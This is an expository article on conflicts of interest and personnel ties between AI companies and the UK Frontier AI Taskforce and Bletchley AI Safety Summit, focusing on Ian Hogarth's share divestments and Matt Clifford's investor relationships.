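# Personnel and advisory ties between AI companies and the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

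## The Taskforce, the summit and the people appointed to run them

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government unit that studied the risks of the most capable AI systems. Ministers announced it in the spring of 2023 and made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, that November. During the same months, the government prepared the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park. The government staffed both the Taskforce and the summit partly from outside the civil service. One technology investor chaired the Taskforce and another helped to run the summit, while the research team included people from AI companies and from non-profits concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. People have disputed ever since whether these ties gave the companies a say in British policy that nobody had openly granted them.

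The ties matter because the Taskforce's justification was its independence. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that "a neutral third party" had to test AI models, or companies would be "marking their own homework". But few neutral people understood the technology. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the Taskforce, employed one researcher in the field, with three years' experience. By the end of October, the research team had 150 years of combined experience, by Hogarth's (2023) count. A government that hires this quickly in such a new field will find many of its recruits in or near the companies it plans to examine.

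### From the first announcement to the AI Security Institute

The idea for the taskforce first appeared in March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of British security and foreign policy. On 24 April ministers announced £100 million for it in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* and named it the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of data and can be used for many different tasks.

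At that point the Taskforce's purpose was largely economic. The money was to go into computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", though they presented safety mainly as a way to win enough trust for businesses and the public to adopt the technology. Matt Clifford, chair of the public research funder ARIA, advised the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary on the new body while they looked for someone to lead it.

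The government announced Ian Hogarth as chair on 18 June. By then the emphasis had moved to safety research. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described such research, ahead of the autumn summit, as the key task for the coming months. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models.

On 10 August the government chose Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, to lead preparations for the summit, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit* (2023). Formal talks with other countries and some AI companies began in the first week of September. On 7 September the Taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced models of the day, and ministers said they had chosen the word to acknowledge the unit's role in evaluating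 risk. The Taskforce kept its economic remit, and on 19 September ministers still expected it to strengthen British AI capability and find uses for the models in the public sector, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries agreed with the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to work together on safety testing. A week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said that an AI Safety Institute would carry on the Taskforce's work. The Technology Secretary established it on 2 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*.

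The Institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, as its staff note at the head of the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office. The same reorganisation, which the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out, created an "AI Taskforce" to drive the government's overall AI strategy. That is a separate body from the Taskforce of 2023, despite the name. Hogarth still chaired the Institute that summer, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

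### Who answered to whom

Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State at DSIT, an unusually short reporting line for the head of a unit inside a department. The government modelled the unit on the pandemic Vaccine Taskforce and promised the chair "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly. It did not publish a list of those decisions when it appointed him.

The ordinary civil service managed the Taskforce's money. DSIT's Permanent Secretary, its most senior official, was the Accounting Officer, who answers to Parliament for how a department spends public funds. A senior DSIT official oversaw the Taskforce's civil servants and reported to the Permanent Secretary. The Taskforce was subject to the same Treasury spending controls and conflicts of interest policy as the rest of DSIT, and to the same business appointment rules, which restrict the jobs people may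 take after they leave government. Ollie Ilott, a director who came from the Prime Minister's private office, led the civil service team day to day.

The external advisory board was outside both lines. Ministers told Parliament that its members would "guide and shape" the work, which goes slightly beyond answering questions, but they announced no budget for the board and no power to approve or block anything. They made Clifford its vice-chair so that he could link the Taskforce's work to the summit preparations, which made him the only person with a formal role in both. Parliament scrutinised these arrangements mostly afterwards. On 8 November, MPs questioned Clifford and a senior DSIT official, Emran Mian, about the summit, as recorded in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

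None of these people could regulate an AI company. The Taskforce was a research team inside a department, and no law gave it the power to demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine. Its access came from the companies' promises. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the Institute, which succeeded the Taskforce, "is not a regulator" and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Ministers were developing regulation separately, through a White Paper of March 2023 that proposed five general principles. By May 2024 Britain had introduced no new AI legislation.

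The Taskforce could affect regulation, but only indirectly. Ministers said that its work offered "vital insights" into the risks of advanced models, and they delayed their response to the White Paper consultation until after the summit so that they could take account of what happened there. The Taskforce also chose whom to hire, which outside organisations to work with and what to show the delegates at Bletchley. Its researchers prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Because the Taskforce issued no licences and imposed no penalties, any influence companies gained through its people would have to show in choices like these.

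### The people appointed in 2023

The table covers the leaders, advisers and research leads Hogarth named in the first progress report, and the two summit representatives. The UK government gave the representatives' backgrounds when it appointed them. "Official" marks a serving civil servant or security official. "None stated" means the government's short biography mentions no tie to a technology company or investor. Such a tie may still have existed, because these biographies are not registers of interests.

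| Person | Post in 2023 | Main earlier or parallel affiliation | Company or investor tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Taskforce | Founder of the start-up Songkick and the venture fund Plural | Investor, with holdings in AI companies |
| Ollie Ilott | Director of the Taskforce | Prime Minister's private office; Cabinet Office | Official; none stated |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board; summit representative | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which backs new start-ups; chair of ARIA | Technology investor |
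| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Université de Montréal; Mila, an AI research institute | None stated |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Former OpenAI team leader |
| Matt Collins | Advisory board | Deputy National Security Adviser | Official; none stated |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Advisory board | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Official; none stated |
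| Alex van Someren | Advisory board | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | Official; former venture capital investor |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board | General practitioner; Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | None stated |
| Yarin Gal | Research Director | University of Oxford | None stated |
| David Krueger | Adviser on the research programme | University of Cambridge | None stated |
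| Jonathan Black | Summit representative | University of Oxford; former Deputy National Security Adviser | Former official; none stated |

Of the twelve, four were serving officials and Black was a former one. Among those five, only van Someren had a stated background in investment, and his biography names no company that trains the most capable AI models. Three others were academics, and Stokes-Lampard was a doctor. The remaining three, Hogarth, Clifford and Christiano, had clear ties to AI companies or technology investment. National security officials outnumbered them on the seven-member board.

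A head count understates these ties, however. Hogarth and Clifford held the chair, the vice-chair of the board and one of the two summit posts, so the investors were in a position to do much of the steering. The table also leaves out most of the research staff. Hogarth did not name them in September, but he listed where they had worked, including DeepMind and Microsoft. In October the Taskforce hired Jade Leung directly from OpenAI, where she had led work on how governments and companies should govern advanced AI.

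### Four kinds of tie

To call all of these people "linked to industry" hides how differently the links work.

A shareholding is the simplest kind of tie. The owner gains when the company's value rises, whatever they think of the company, and the interest ends once they sell the shares. For example, when Hogarth was appointed, the government said he had agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for those models.

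The effects of employment last longer. Christiano used to run the team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Former employees keep their friendships and knowledge, and probably some sense of which safety measures are reasonable to ask for. They cannot sell any of this, and much of it is why a government wants to hire them. Someone who hopes to join a company may also treat it gently years before there is an offer, when there is nothing yet to declare. Clifford took a post at Anthropic in 2026 while he was still chair of ARIA. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Her complaint concerned ARIA, and the appointment is not evidence that Clifford had such a job in mind in 2023.

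Contracts and partnerships between organisations continue when individual staff leave. ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their unreleased systems when the Taskforce took it on as a partner. Such a tester depends on the companies for access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if none of its employees own shares in them. A form covering individuals' finances may not reveal this incentive. The Taskforce was in much the same position, because it too depended on access that the companies could withdraw.

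Shared funders or beliefs are the loosest tie and the hardest to judge. In the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth described a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area on which he learned that AI researchers had been urging their contacts to join the Taskforce, and that others had spent "their goodwill with company leaders" to promote its work. He thanked an "emerging international network of people who take this technology seriously". Such a network can matter even if no money changes hands, because its members will tend to trust one another and find the same risks pressing. Two charities that depend on grants from the same foundation can become close in a similar way. People cannot rid themselves of a belief by selling shares or withdrawing from a decision. Agreement is also poor evidence of influence, because the same facts may have persuaded both people.

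### Conflict of interest, revolving door, capture and influence

Much of the argument about the Taskforce turns on four terms that writers often use as if they meant the same thing.

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could affect how someone carries out a public duty, or that others could reasonably think might. The government's notice on Hogarth's appointment covered interests that were "actual, potential or perceived". An actual conflict concerns a decision the person has to make now. A potential conflict would arise if the work changed, for instance if the Taskforce began to test a company in which a member held shares. A perceived conflict is one that an outsider might reasonably suspect, even if the person has no real stake.

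The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between government posts and the companies those posts deal with. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. The term fits the Taskforce loosely because the Taskforce regulated nobody, so critics who use it must mean either that the Taskforce's advice served the companies or that wider policy did. Informal influence affects public decisions through relationships, shared assumptions or reliance on someone's expertise, outside any formal submission or vote.

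Suppose an official owns £10,000 of shares in Company A, which is bidding against Company B for a government contract, and she has to sign off the result. Three assessors who have never met her score the bids without seeing the companies' names. B wins easily, and she signs. She had a conflict of interest from the day A bid, even though her shares didn't affect the outcome.

Now suppose she had sold the shares a year earlier, but had asked an old colleague at A what the contract should require and copied his answer into the specification. Her declaration of interests would be blank, but A would have shaped the decision before anyone opened a bid.

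## Ian Hogarth's investments and how the conflict was handled

Hogarth's shareholdings were the clearest conflict of interest in the Taskforce, because he had invested in several AI companies of the kind it planned to test. DSIT had him sell most of the relevant shares on terms that stopped him profiting from his time in office. It took much longer to tell the public what it had agreed, and some important facts about the sales are still missing.

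### What he owned

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology register last updated in February 2025, is the most complete account. It lists four investments that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, which trains the Claude models; Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion; Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI safety; and Lakera, which sells software that protects AI applications from attack.

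These holdings gave Hogarth conflicting financial interests. An Anthropic shareholder might prefer gentle testing, whereas a Lakera shareholder would gain if businesses and governments worried more about AI and bought more protection. His stake in how the government judged particular companies and risks was reason enough to sell, although the portfolio as a whole did not necessarily give him a reason to go easy on the industry.

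Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive "no personal financial gain" from them. The register does not include his reason for keeping them or details of the arrangements, such as whether he promised any proceeds to charity or could recover his original investment.

Hogarth was free to keep other investments that DSIT judged to be unrelated to the Taskforce. The register does not name them, but his directorships in February 2025 give some idea of what kinds of companies DSIT considered unrelated. They included Unitary, which uses AI to moderate online content, and Oriole Networks, which develops optical networks for data centres. Many people would call both AI companies, but the June 2023 announcement referred to a much narrower group, companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. DSIT also judged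 the investments of Hogarth's spouse, who runs a carbon removal start-up, to be out of scope.

Much therefore depended on how the department defined the scope. Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, described the process to MPs on 13 December 2023 (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Officials first decided what the Taskforce would work on. Munby then sat down with Hogarth and "went through every single line of his portfolio". The government also promised regular checks in case the Taskforce's work changed and brought new companies into scope.

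### The conditions on his work

The agreement between Hogarth and Munby took effect on 14 June 2023, four days before the government announced Hogarth's appointment. It required Hogarth to sell shares. He also had to withdraw from procurement decisions involving any company in which he had a financial interest. As published, this condition did not cover other decisions, such as which model to test first or which risks to show the delegates at Bletchley, so protection against a conflict of interest in those decisions depended on the sale of his shares.

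He also agreed not to share non-public information with his outside interests. The Taskforce expected to see AI models early, and an investor could benefit from knowing what the next models will be able to do. This promise is hard to police because the chair could use what he learned without sharing it. For example, if he learned that next year's models will draft legal contracts very well, he could vote against his fund investing in a start-up that drafts contracts, without telling anyone why.

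Hogarth kept his job at Plural, his venture capital firm, where he is a general partner. General partners usually help choose investments and take a share of the profits. He agreed to stay out of decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Institute's scope. The condition also covers any "direct economic interest" in those companies, but the wording leaves unclear whether he had to give up such an interest or only stay out of decisions about it. Pooled funds in which he is a passive minority investor are exempt.

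Plural could keep investing in such companies without him. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), both Hogarth and his "investment platform" had already invested extensively in businesses directly associated with his new policy area. The register does not list Plural's investments, so an outsider cannot tell from it how often he would have had to recuse himself. This omission is the weakest part of the arrangement, because a partner in a venture firm acquires a new interest every time the firm invests.

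### Selling at the June 2023 price

Shares in private companies take time to sell because the seller has to find a buyer directly, and Hogarth started work before he had sold everything. DSIT dealt with this by fixing the sale price of each holding at its value when he became chair.

Suppose an official owns 10,000 shares in a company, worth £10 each on the day she takes up her post. These figures are invented because the register gives neither the size of Hogarth's stakes nor the prices he received. The table shows what she would get in an ordinary sale, under Hogarth's rule, and under a slightly different rule that Clifford accepted in 2025 for one of his holdings. Under Clifford's terms, which appear in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, the starting price was only a maximum.

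| Share price on the day of sale | Ordinary sale | At the starting price (Hogarth) | At no more than the starting price (Clifford) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £400,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| £10 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| £4 | £40,000 | £100,000, if anyone will pay it | £40,000 |

If the share price has quadrupled, she gets £100,000 for shares worth £400,000, the same amount she would have got by selling on her first morning. She can't earn anything on these shares by raising the company's value while in office, and she has no reason to delay the sale in the hope of a better price. Unlike recusal, the rule also works for decisions that nobody thought to list in advance.

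It works less well if the price falls. Few buyers would pay £10 for a share worth £4, so she would probably get about £40,000 under either rule. Until she sells, she can still lose money if the company does badly, and an alarming test result from her own unit might cause this. This would have mattered for Hogarth only if a company had fallen below its June 2023 value before he sold.

When the price rises, the £300,000 that she gives up goes to the buyer. If the buyer is a friend or business partner, they gain at her expense. If the buyer is the company itself, its other shareholders benefit from a discount given by the person who is supposed to examine its products. This need not be improper, because she did not choose the price. But the buyer's identity matters more under this rule than in an ordinary sale, and the register does not list buyers.

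Someone also has to decide what the shares were worth at the start, which is not obvious for a private company. Clifford's terms allowed him to use the most recent valuation or, if there had been none in the previous 12 months, a price he agreed with the company. The register does not include a valuation method for Hogarth's shares.

The published terms do not stop Hogarth from reinvesting in the same companies after he leaves, whereas Clifford's 2025 terms kept some limits in place for ten weeks after his post ended.

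Still, the arrangement seems to have cost Hogarth a good deal. He was unpaid, and he told peers on 12 September 2023 that selling had been "a reasonably expensive thing to do" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Munby spoke of "significant personal cost". Neither gave a figure. If Hogarth had cared mainly about the value of these shares, he would have done better to turn the job down.

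### When he sold

The register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) doesn't date the sales, and neither their exact dates nor the buyers are established, but officials' statements narrow the period. In September 2023, Hogarth spoke of "waiting until it is all done". On 13 December, Munby said that the divestments "will take place" at the June value, and that DSIT might publish more once they were complete. By February 2025, the register recorded that Hogarth had sold.

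Hogarth completed the last of the sales between mid-December 2023 and February 2025. He may have sold individual holdings earlier, but at least one sale was still outstanding six weeks after the Bletchley summit. Throughout the time the unit was called the Taskforce, its chair therefore still owned some shares that DSIT had judged to conflict with its work. The fixed price meant he could not gain from a rise in their value, and the recusal condition would have kept him out of purchases from those companies.

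### Faculty

The hardest case was Hogarth's stake in Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies. DSIT decided the holding was not a problem because it judged Faculty to be outside the Taskforce's scope, but Hogarth sold his shares anyway. Faculty became one of the Taskforce's partners. Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board, had also owned shares in the company.

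The register gives no reason for the ruling on scope. The ruling makes sense if DSIT was asking whether Faculty built foundation models or safety tools for them, because much of Faculty's business is applying AI to clients' problems. But a consultancy can also gain from a government unit by working for it, just as a developer can. The recusal condition could cover such work, since it applied to procurement from any company in which Hogarth had a financial interest, whether or not DSIT had judged the company to be in scope.

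The order of events therefore matters. If Hogarth sold before the Taskforce considered Faculty, he had no shares left to influence him. If he sold afterwards, he should have withdrawn from any decision to buy its services, and the fixed price would have stopped him profiting if the contract raised the company's value. The order is not established, because the register gives no date for his sale of Faculty shares and does not record whether he withdrew from a decision about the company. Munby's evidence to MPs does not settle it either, because she was talking about holdings within the Taskforce's scope.

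More is known about Clifford's shares. He became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025, on terms that required him to make reasonable efforts to sell his Faculty shares as soon as he could, so he must still have owned some when he agreed to the terms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recorded in February 2025 that he had sold them all. Unless he bought them after 2023, he owned them when Faculty became a Taskforce partner.

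That does not show that Clifford helped Faculty get the work. The advisory board had no announced power over contracts, and there is no public record of him taking part in a discussion about the company. But the department's narrow definition of scope left a gap. In Clifford's 2025 terms, the department used a much wider definition that included companies that develop and deploy AI applications. That definition would have covered Faculty in 2023, but his new post had a broader remit, so the change is not an admission that the earlier definition was wrong.

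### How the details became public

The UK government first addressed Hogarth's conflicts in a note to editors in its June 2023 announcement. The note gave share sales as an example of the steps he had agreed to, but named no companies and set no deadline. Officials were putting mitigations in place "with effect from the start of his role". Readers could easily have taken this to mean he would own no relevant shares once he began work.

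On 12 September, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the Lords committee, told Hogarth that some conflict of interest was inevitable in such an appointment. She asked how DSIT was managing his, particularly "the business that is still investing" in new technologies, which presumably meant Plural. Hogarth said he had gone through his investments with Munby and agreed to sell some of them. He did not name the companies or mention Plural. Another witness that afternoon, Stability AI's head of public policy, welcomed Hogarth's appointment.

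Stowell suggested DSIT should publish the steps it had taken, for Hogarth's protection as much as anybody's. He said he would welcome this, but that the companies' handling of the sales was a reason to wait until the sales were finished. On 22 September she wrote to Munby asking for more information.

Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement setting out the measures, but that it was "commercially sensitive" and she would not publish it. She wrote that they had examined his direct and indirect holdings, and that the remedy for each depended on the business and the type of holding. She did not name any company or mention the fixed price, but she offered to meet Stowell to discuss the details.

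That month *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), published by the campaign group The Citizens, called the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". This was much stronger than anything the Lords committee later concluded, but the public had no official list of Hogarth's holdings to check it against.

MPs pressed the same point in December. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, told them that people with the right expertise would naturally have some conflicts, because otherwise they would have had nothing to do with AI. Munby explained the fixed price, which she had not done in her letter. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked whether the department would publish evidence of the sales. Munby said the department might give further details once the sales were complete, but would not normally publish running updates. "We just have to take your word for it", Long Bailey replied.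 Munby said this was how the government's process usually worked.

### What the Lords committee found

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private before publishing its conclusions on 2 February 2024. It praised Hogarth's commitment to public service, acknowledged his financial loss and was "reassured by the seriousness" with which the government treated the issue. It also wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy.

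This last statement carries some weight because the committee criticised the government in the same report for moving too far towards a narrow focus on AI safety, yet did not blame Hogarth's shares for it. However, its inquiry was about large language models in general. The committee did not set out to trace how each decision was made, and it did not publish what Munby had told it. Its statement is good evidence that it had seen no sign of such a link, but weaker evidence that there was none.

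The committee criticised the government's disclosure, saying it had set no deadline for confirming that the mitigations were complete and had published too little about the kinds of mitigation. It thought that the mere perception of a conflict could damage confidence in the government's work on AI. For high-profile AI posts, it recommended more information at the start about the types of mitigation, and public confirmation within six months of the appointment that they were complete.

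In Hogarth's case, that deadline would have fallen in mid-December 2023, six months after his appointment and in the same week that Munby told MPs the sales were unfinished. The department could not truthfully have made the statement on time, but it would have had to explain the delay, and the public would have learned that the chair still had shares to sell.

DSIT rejected the report's findings in a statement on the day the report was published. Stowell complained about this four days later, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). Donelan's reply addressed the balance between safety and innovation but not conflicts of interest.

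Donelan's (2024) formal reply, dated 17 April, addressed conflicts of interest in one short paragraph. The government agreed that it should guard against them. Everyone who joined the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare their interests, which the department handled through a process the Permanent Secretary had agreed. The committee had asked about people in high-profile posts, but this answer was about research staff. Donelan neither accepted nor rejected the six-month statement. Parliament published the reply on 2 May, according to the UK government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024). Stowell wrote back the same day, and the UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* presented copyright and market competition as the matters that needed more action.

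DSIT's register eventually named the four companies and described the fixed price. The page existed in some form before February 2025, but the date it first named the companies is not established. Their names were public within 20 months of Hogarth's appointment.

### Commercial confidentiality and public checking

Munby had a reasonable argument for keeping some of this private. If buyers know that an investor must sell, they can offer less. A company trying to raise money may also suffer if people hear that an early backer is selling, even for reasons unrelated to the company. Munby told MPs that running updates on large private holdings would in some cases be "market moving".

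This justifies secrecy about the size of the stakes and the progress of the sales while Hogarth was still looking for buyers, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold the companies' names. The June 2023 announcement had already described the kind of company whose shares he would sell, so anybody who knew what he owned could work out much of the list. Some of his holdings were easy to find. The Lords committee cited his own website and Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-ups, to document his investments.

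The argument hardly applies to the other conditions. Publishing the recusal rule, the promise of confidentiality or the general limits on his work at Plural would not have lowered the price of anyone's shares. DSIT could have issued a summary of these in June 2023 and kept the signed statement private. Its later practice suggests this was possible, since it published 15 detailed conditions for Clifford's 2025 post. The UK government also released his appointment letter and related documents in response to a freedom of information request, with some personal information removed.

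Even the register contains more public information about what Hogarth promised than about what he did. It does not show when he sold, who bought or whether he ever withdrew from a decision. To judge whether the arrangement worked, the public must still rely mainly on the department that designed it. The committee's private meeting with Munby partly made up for this, because it let people outside the government ask about details that she would not publish. But the peers did not say whether they had seen the signed statement or checked any of the sales.

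DSIT therefore managed the financial conflict better than its critics could have known at the time, and it was largely responsible for what they didn't know. The fixed price was a serious safeguard, but it lost much of its value for public trust because DSIT left it out of both the June announcement and the October letter.

### How long he remained chair

Hogarth stayed on through both of the unit's later name changes. The register lists his time at the Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute as one continuous post, from 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024. His next term was due to end on 9 December 2025.

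He was still chair in the summer of 2026, so the government must have extended his term or reappointed him. The date and terms of that decision are not established.

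## Matt Clifford and the organisation of the summit

Clifford's ties to AI companies came more from his relationships with people than from owning shares. Two founders of DeepMind had invested in his firm, and in the autumn of 2023 he negotiated with the leading developers on the Prime Minister's behalf. How much these ties matter depends partly on what he had the power to decide, which is harder to find out than what he owned.

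### Who prepared the summit

Rishi Sunak promised the summit in June 2023. Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm's briefing dated 10 August, still listed as open questions who in the government was in charge and whether China could take part.

That day the government named Clifford and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's representatives. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* described their shared task as "rallying leading AI nations, companies and experts". A later government announcement said they would "spearhead talks and negotiations". Diplomats call such a representative a sherpa, someone who works out most of an agreement before the leaders meet. Black had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20. He held an Oxford fellowship but was on leave from the civil service, as Clifford told the House of Commons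 Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Clifford came from business, and the government called him one of the only private sector representatives to get such a role. Public accounts do not show how the two divided the work.

Henry de Zoete was Downing Street's own adviser on AI. His Oxford Martin School profile, *Henry de Zoete*, credits him with leading Britain's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of the AI Safety Institute. A 2024 TIME profile of Clifford credits him with leading the summit negotiations. Both could be true if de Zoete ran the policy from Downing Street while Clifford handled the negotiations. But short profiles tend to flatter their subjects, and neither of these ties its subject to a particular decision about the agenda or the guests.

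Clifford worked from DSIT. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who gave evidence beside him, told MPs that the officials and ministers who handled the G7's talks on AI had also set up the summit. Other government staff volunteered to look after the visitors and had no say over policy in that role. In FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit*, one volunteer describes arranging meetings for the Australian delegation and finding umbrellas when a storm arrived.

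Less is known about secondees, people whose employers lent them to the government. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) named two, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways to govern new technology. They joined the Taskforce to design tests of AI's effects on society. Their work may have been used at Bletchley, because one of the Taskforce's demonstrations there covered bias. But they were not on the summit team, and it is unclear whether that team had any secondees.

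### Who chose the agenda and the guests

Sunak decided to hold the summit, and the government had chosen its subject by the time it announced the two representatives. In that announcement, it said the summit would consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development". Clifford may have influenced this choice earlier, since he was advising ministers on the Taskforce that spring and, according to TIME, helped design it.

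In early September, as formal talks began, the UK government published five objectives for the summit. DSIT then consulted more widely. It planned 24 events, and its partners included the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute, the trade body techUK and the Founders Forum, a network of technology entrepreneurs. DSIT's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summarises these discussions, including concerns about jobs, deepfakes and rules that favour large companies. Because the consultation came after the objectives were published, participants could add to the discussion but had little chance to change the summit's purpose.

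The most disputed invitation went to China. Clifford said in ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford* that the government had decided early on that an international discussion of AI would not be credible without China. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) reports that former Prime Minister Liz Truss sent her objection to Sunak, so she evidently thought he could reverse the decision. Clifford then travelled to Beijing with other members of the summit teams, where they tried to include officials, companies and academics on the invitation list. He therefore helped to choose the Chinese guests, even if he did not decide whether to invite China.

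Clifford seems to have been most closely involved in planning the second day, which had two meetings. Donelan chaired one for ministers from every country present, including China. Sunak chaired the other, where allied governments and AI companies discussed safety testing. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that "we" had judged early on that China should not join the meeting on testing. He explained that the governments in that meeting already cooperated on security, and that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

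He also said that "we" had invited nine developers to the second day. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added the French company Mistral, because it released open-source models, and Elon Musk's X. All nine made a non-binding agreement to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. The White House list is enough to explain most of the invitations, since any organiser who wanted the leading developers to attend would have invited Google and OpenAI. Choosing Mistral and X took more judgement, but Clifford did not say who had proposed them.

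Mian also spoke in the first person plural when he told MPs about "our judgments about whom to invite" from universities and civil society. In these answers, "we" could mean the two representatives, DSIT or the whole government. By his own account, Clifford was part of the group that planned the second day and drew up at least some of the invitations, so he did more than carry messages. But no public evidence shows that he had the final say on any of it, and Sunak, who chaired the meeting with the companies, could presumably have overruled him.

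### The investors in Entrepreneur First

Clifford founded Entrepreneur First with Alice Bentinck in about 2011. The firm looks for people who might start a technology company, introduces them to possible co-founders and invests in them, often before they have an idea for a product.

The Citizens reported in October 2023 that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017. UKTN's *Tech startup accelerator Entrepreneur First lands $12.4m* (2017) confirms this, naming both men among the investors in a round led by the venture capital firm Greylock Partners. They invested again in June 2022, when UKTN (2022) listed them alongside LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Entrepreneurs First, as the firm now calls itself, still named both as backers in March 2026. They were therefore very likely shareholders while Clifford was preparing the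 summit.

DeepMind's founders invested in Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First. According to City AM's *Tech startup incubator Entrepreneur First raises $12m and gets LinkedIn founder’s backing*, the 2017 round paid for the firm's own expansion, not for a new investment fund. Having Hassabis as an investor gave Clifford no share in Google DeepMind, so he would not have gained through this tie if the company's value had risen after the summit. Hogarth, by contrast, owned part of Anthropic and would ordinarily have gained from a rise in its value.

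A founder still has reasons to keep his investors happy, since they may vote on important decisions and he may want more money from them later. When an MP asked Clifford why he was not going to work for the AI Safety Institute, he replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". It was a light remark, but Hassabis was very probably one of those shareholders, and he ran a company that Clifford was asking to open its models to government testers. The news reports do not give the size of Hassabis's stake, which may have been small given the number of investors in each round.

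Hoffman is the best example of what such a tie could do. In the summer of 2022 he was an investor in Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First, and attended its board meetings while also sitting on OpenAI's board. After one Entrepreneur First meeting he showed Clifford an early version of ChatGPT, according to *Matt Clifford*, Clarke's (2025) profile for the Observer. Clifford asked whether Hoffman had shown it to any governments, and Hoffman said he had not. Clifford then arranged a meeting between Sunak, who was soon to become Prime Minister, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder. None of this required anyone to gain from a shareholding. The effect on policy may have been modest at first, since Clarke's sources said Sunak did not immediately grasp the implications of what he had seen.

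Clifford's own business also gave him an interest in how Britain regulated AI. He told MPs that his day job was helping people build technology companies, "primarily in AI". He said that small companies would not train their own large models, so safety testing should fall on the few developers that did, and he praised the government's White Paper for leaving everyone else alone. This may well be good policy, and he argued for it openly. It would also suit an investor in start-ups. Developers such as Google and OpenAI would pay to make the models safe and his companies could build on them, so his financial interests were not identical to the developers'.

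### What his register lists

The government first published a register of Clifford's interests on 10 October 2024, eleven months after the summit. The fullest version, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology updated in February 2025, lists 40 direct investments, four companies he held through a partnership, and six private funds. He had since sold one of the direct investments, in Faculty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list, but some companies that work closely with AI are, such as Helsing, which develops it for defence.

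The register does not date any purchase, so it cannot show what Clifford owned in August 2023. He may have bought some of these shares after the summit, or sold others before anyone published a list. The register also does not give the size of his stakes, and DSIT treated the value of individual shareholdings as personal information when it answered a freedom of information request.

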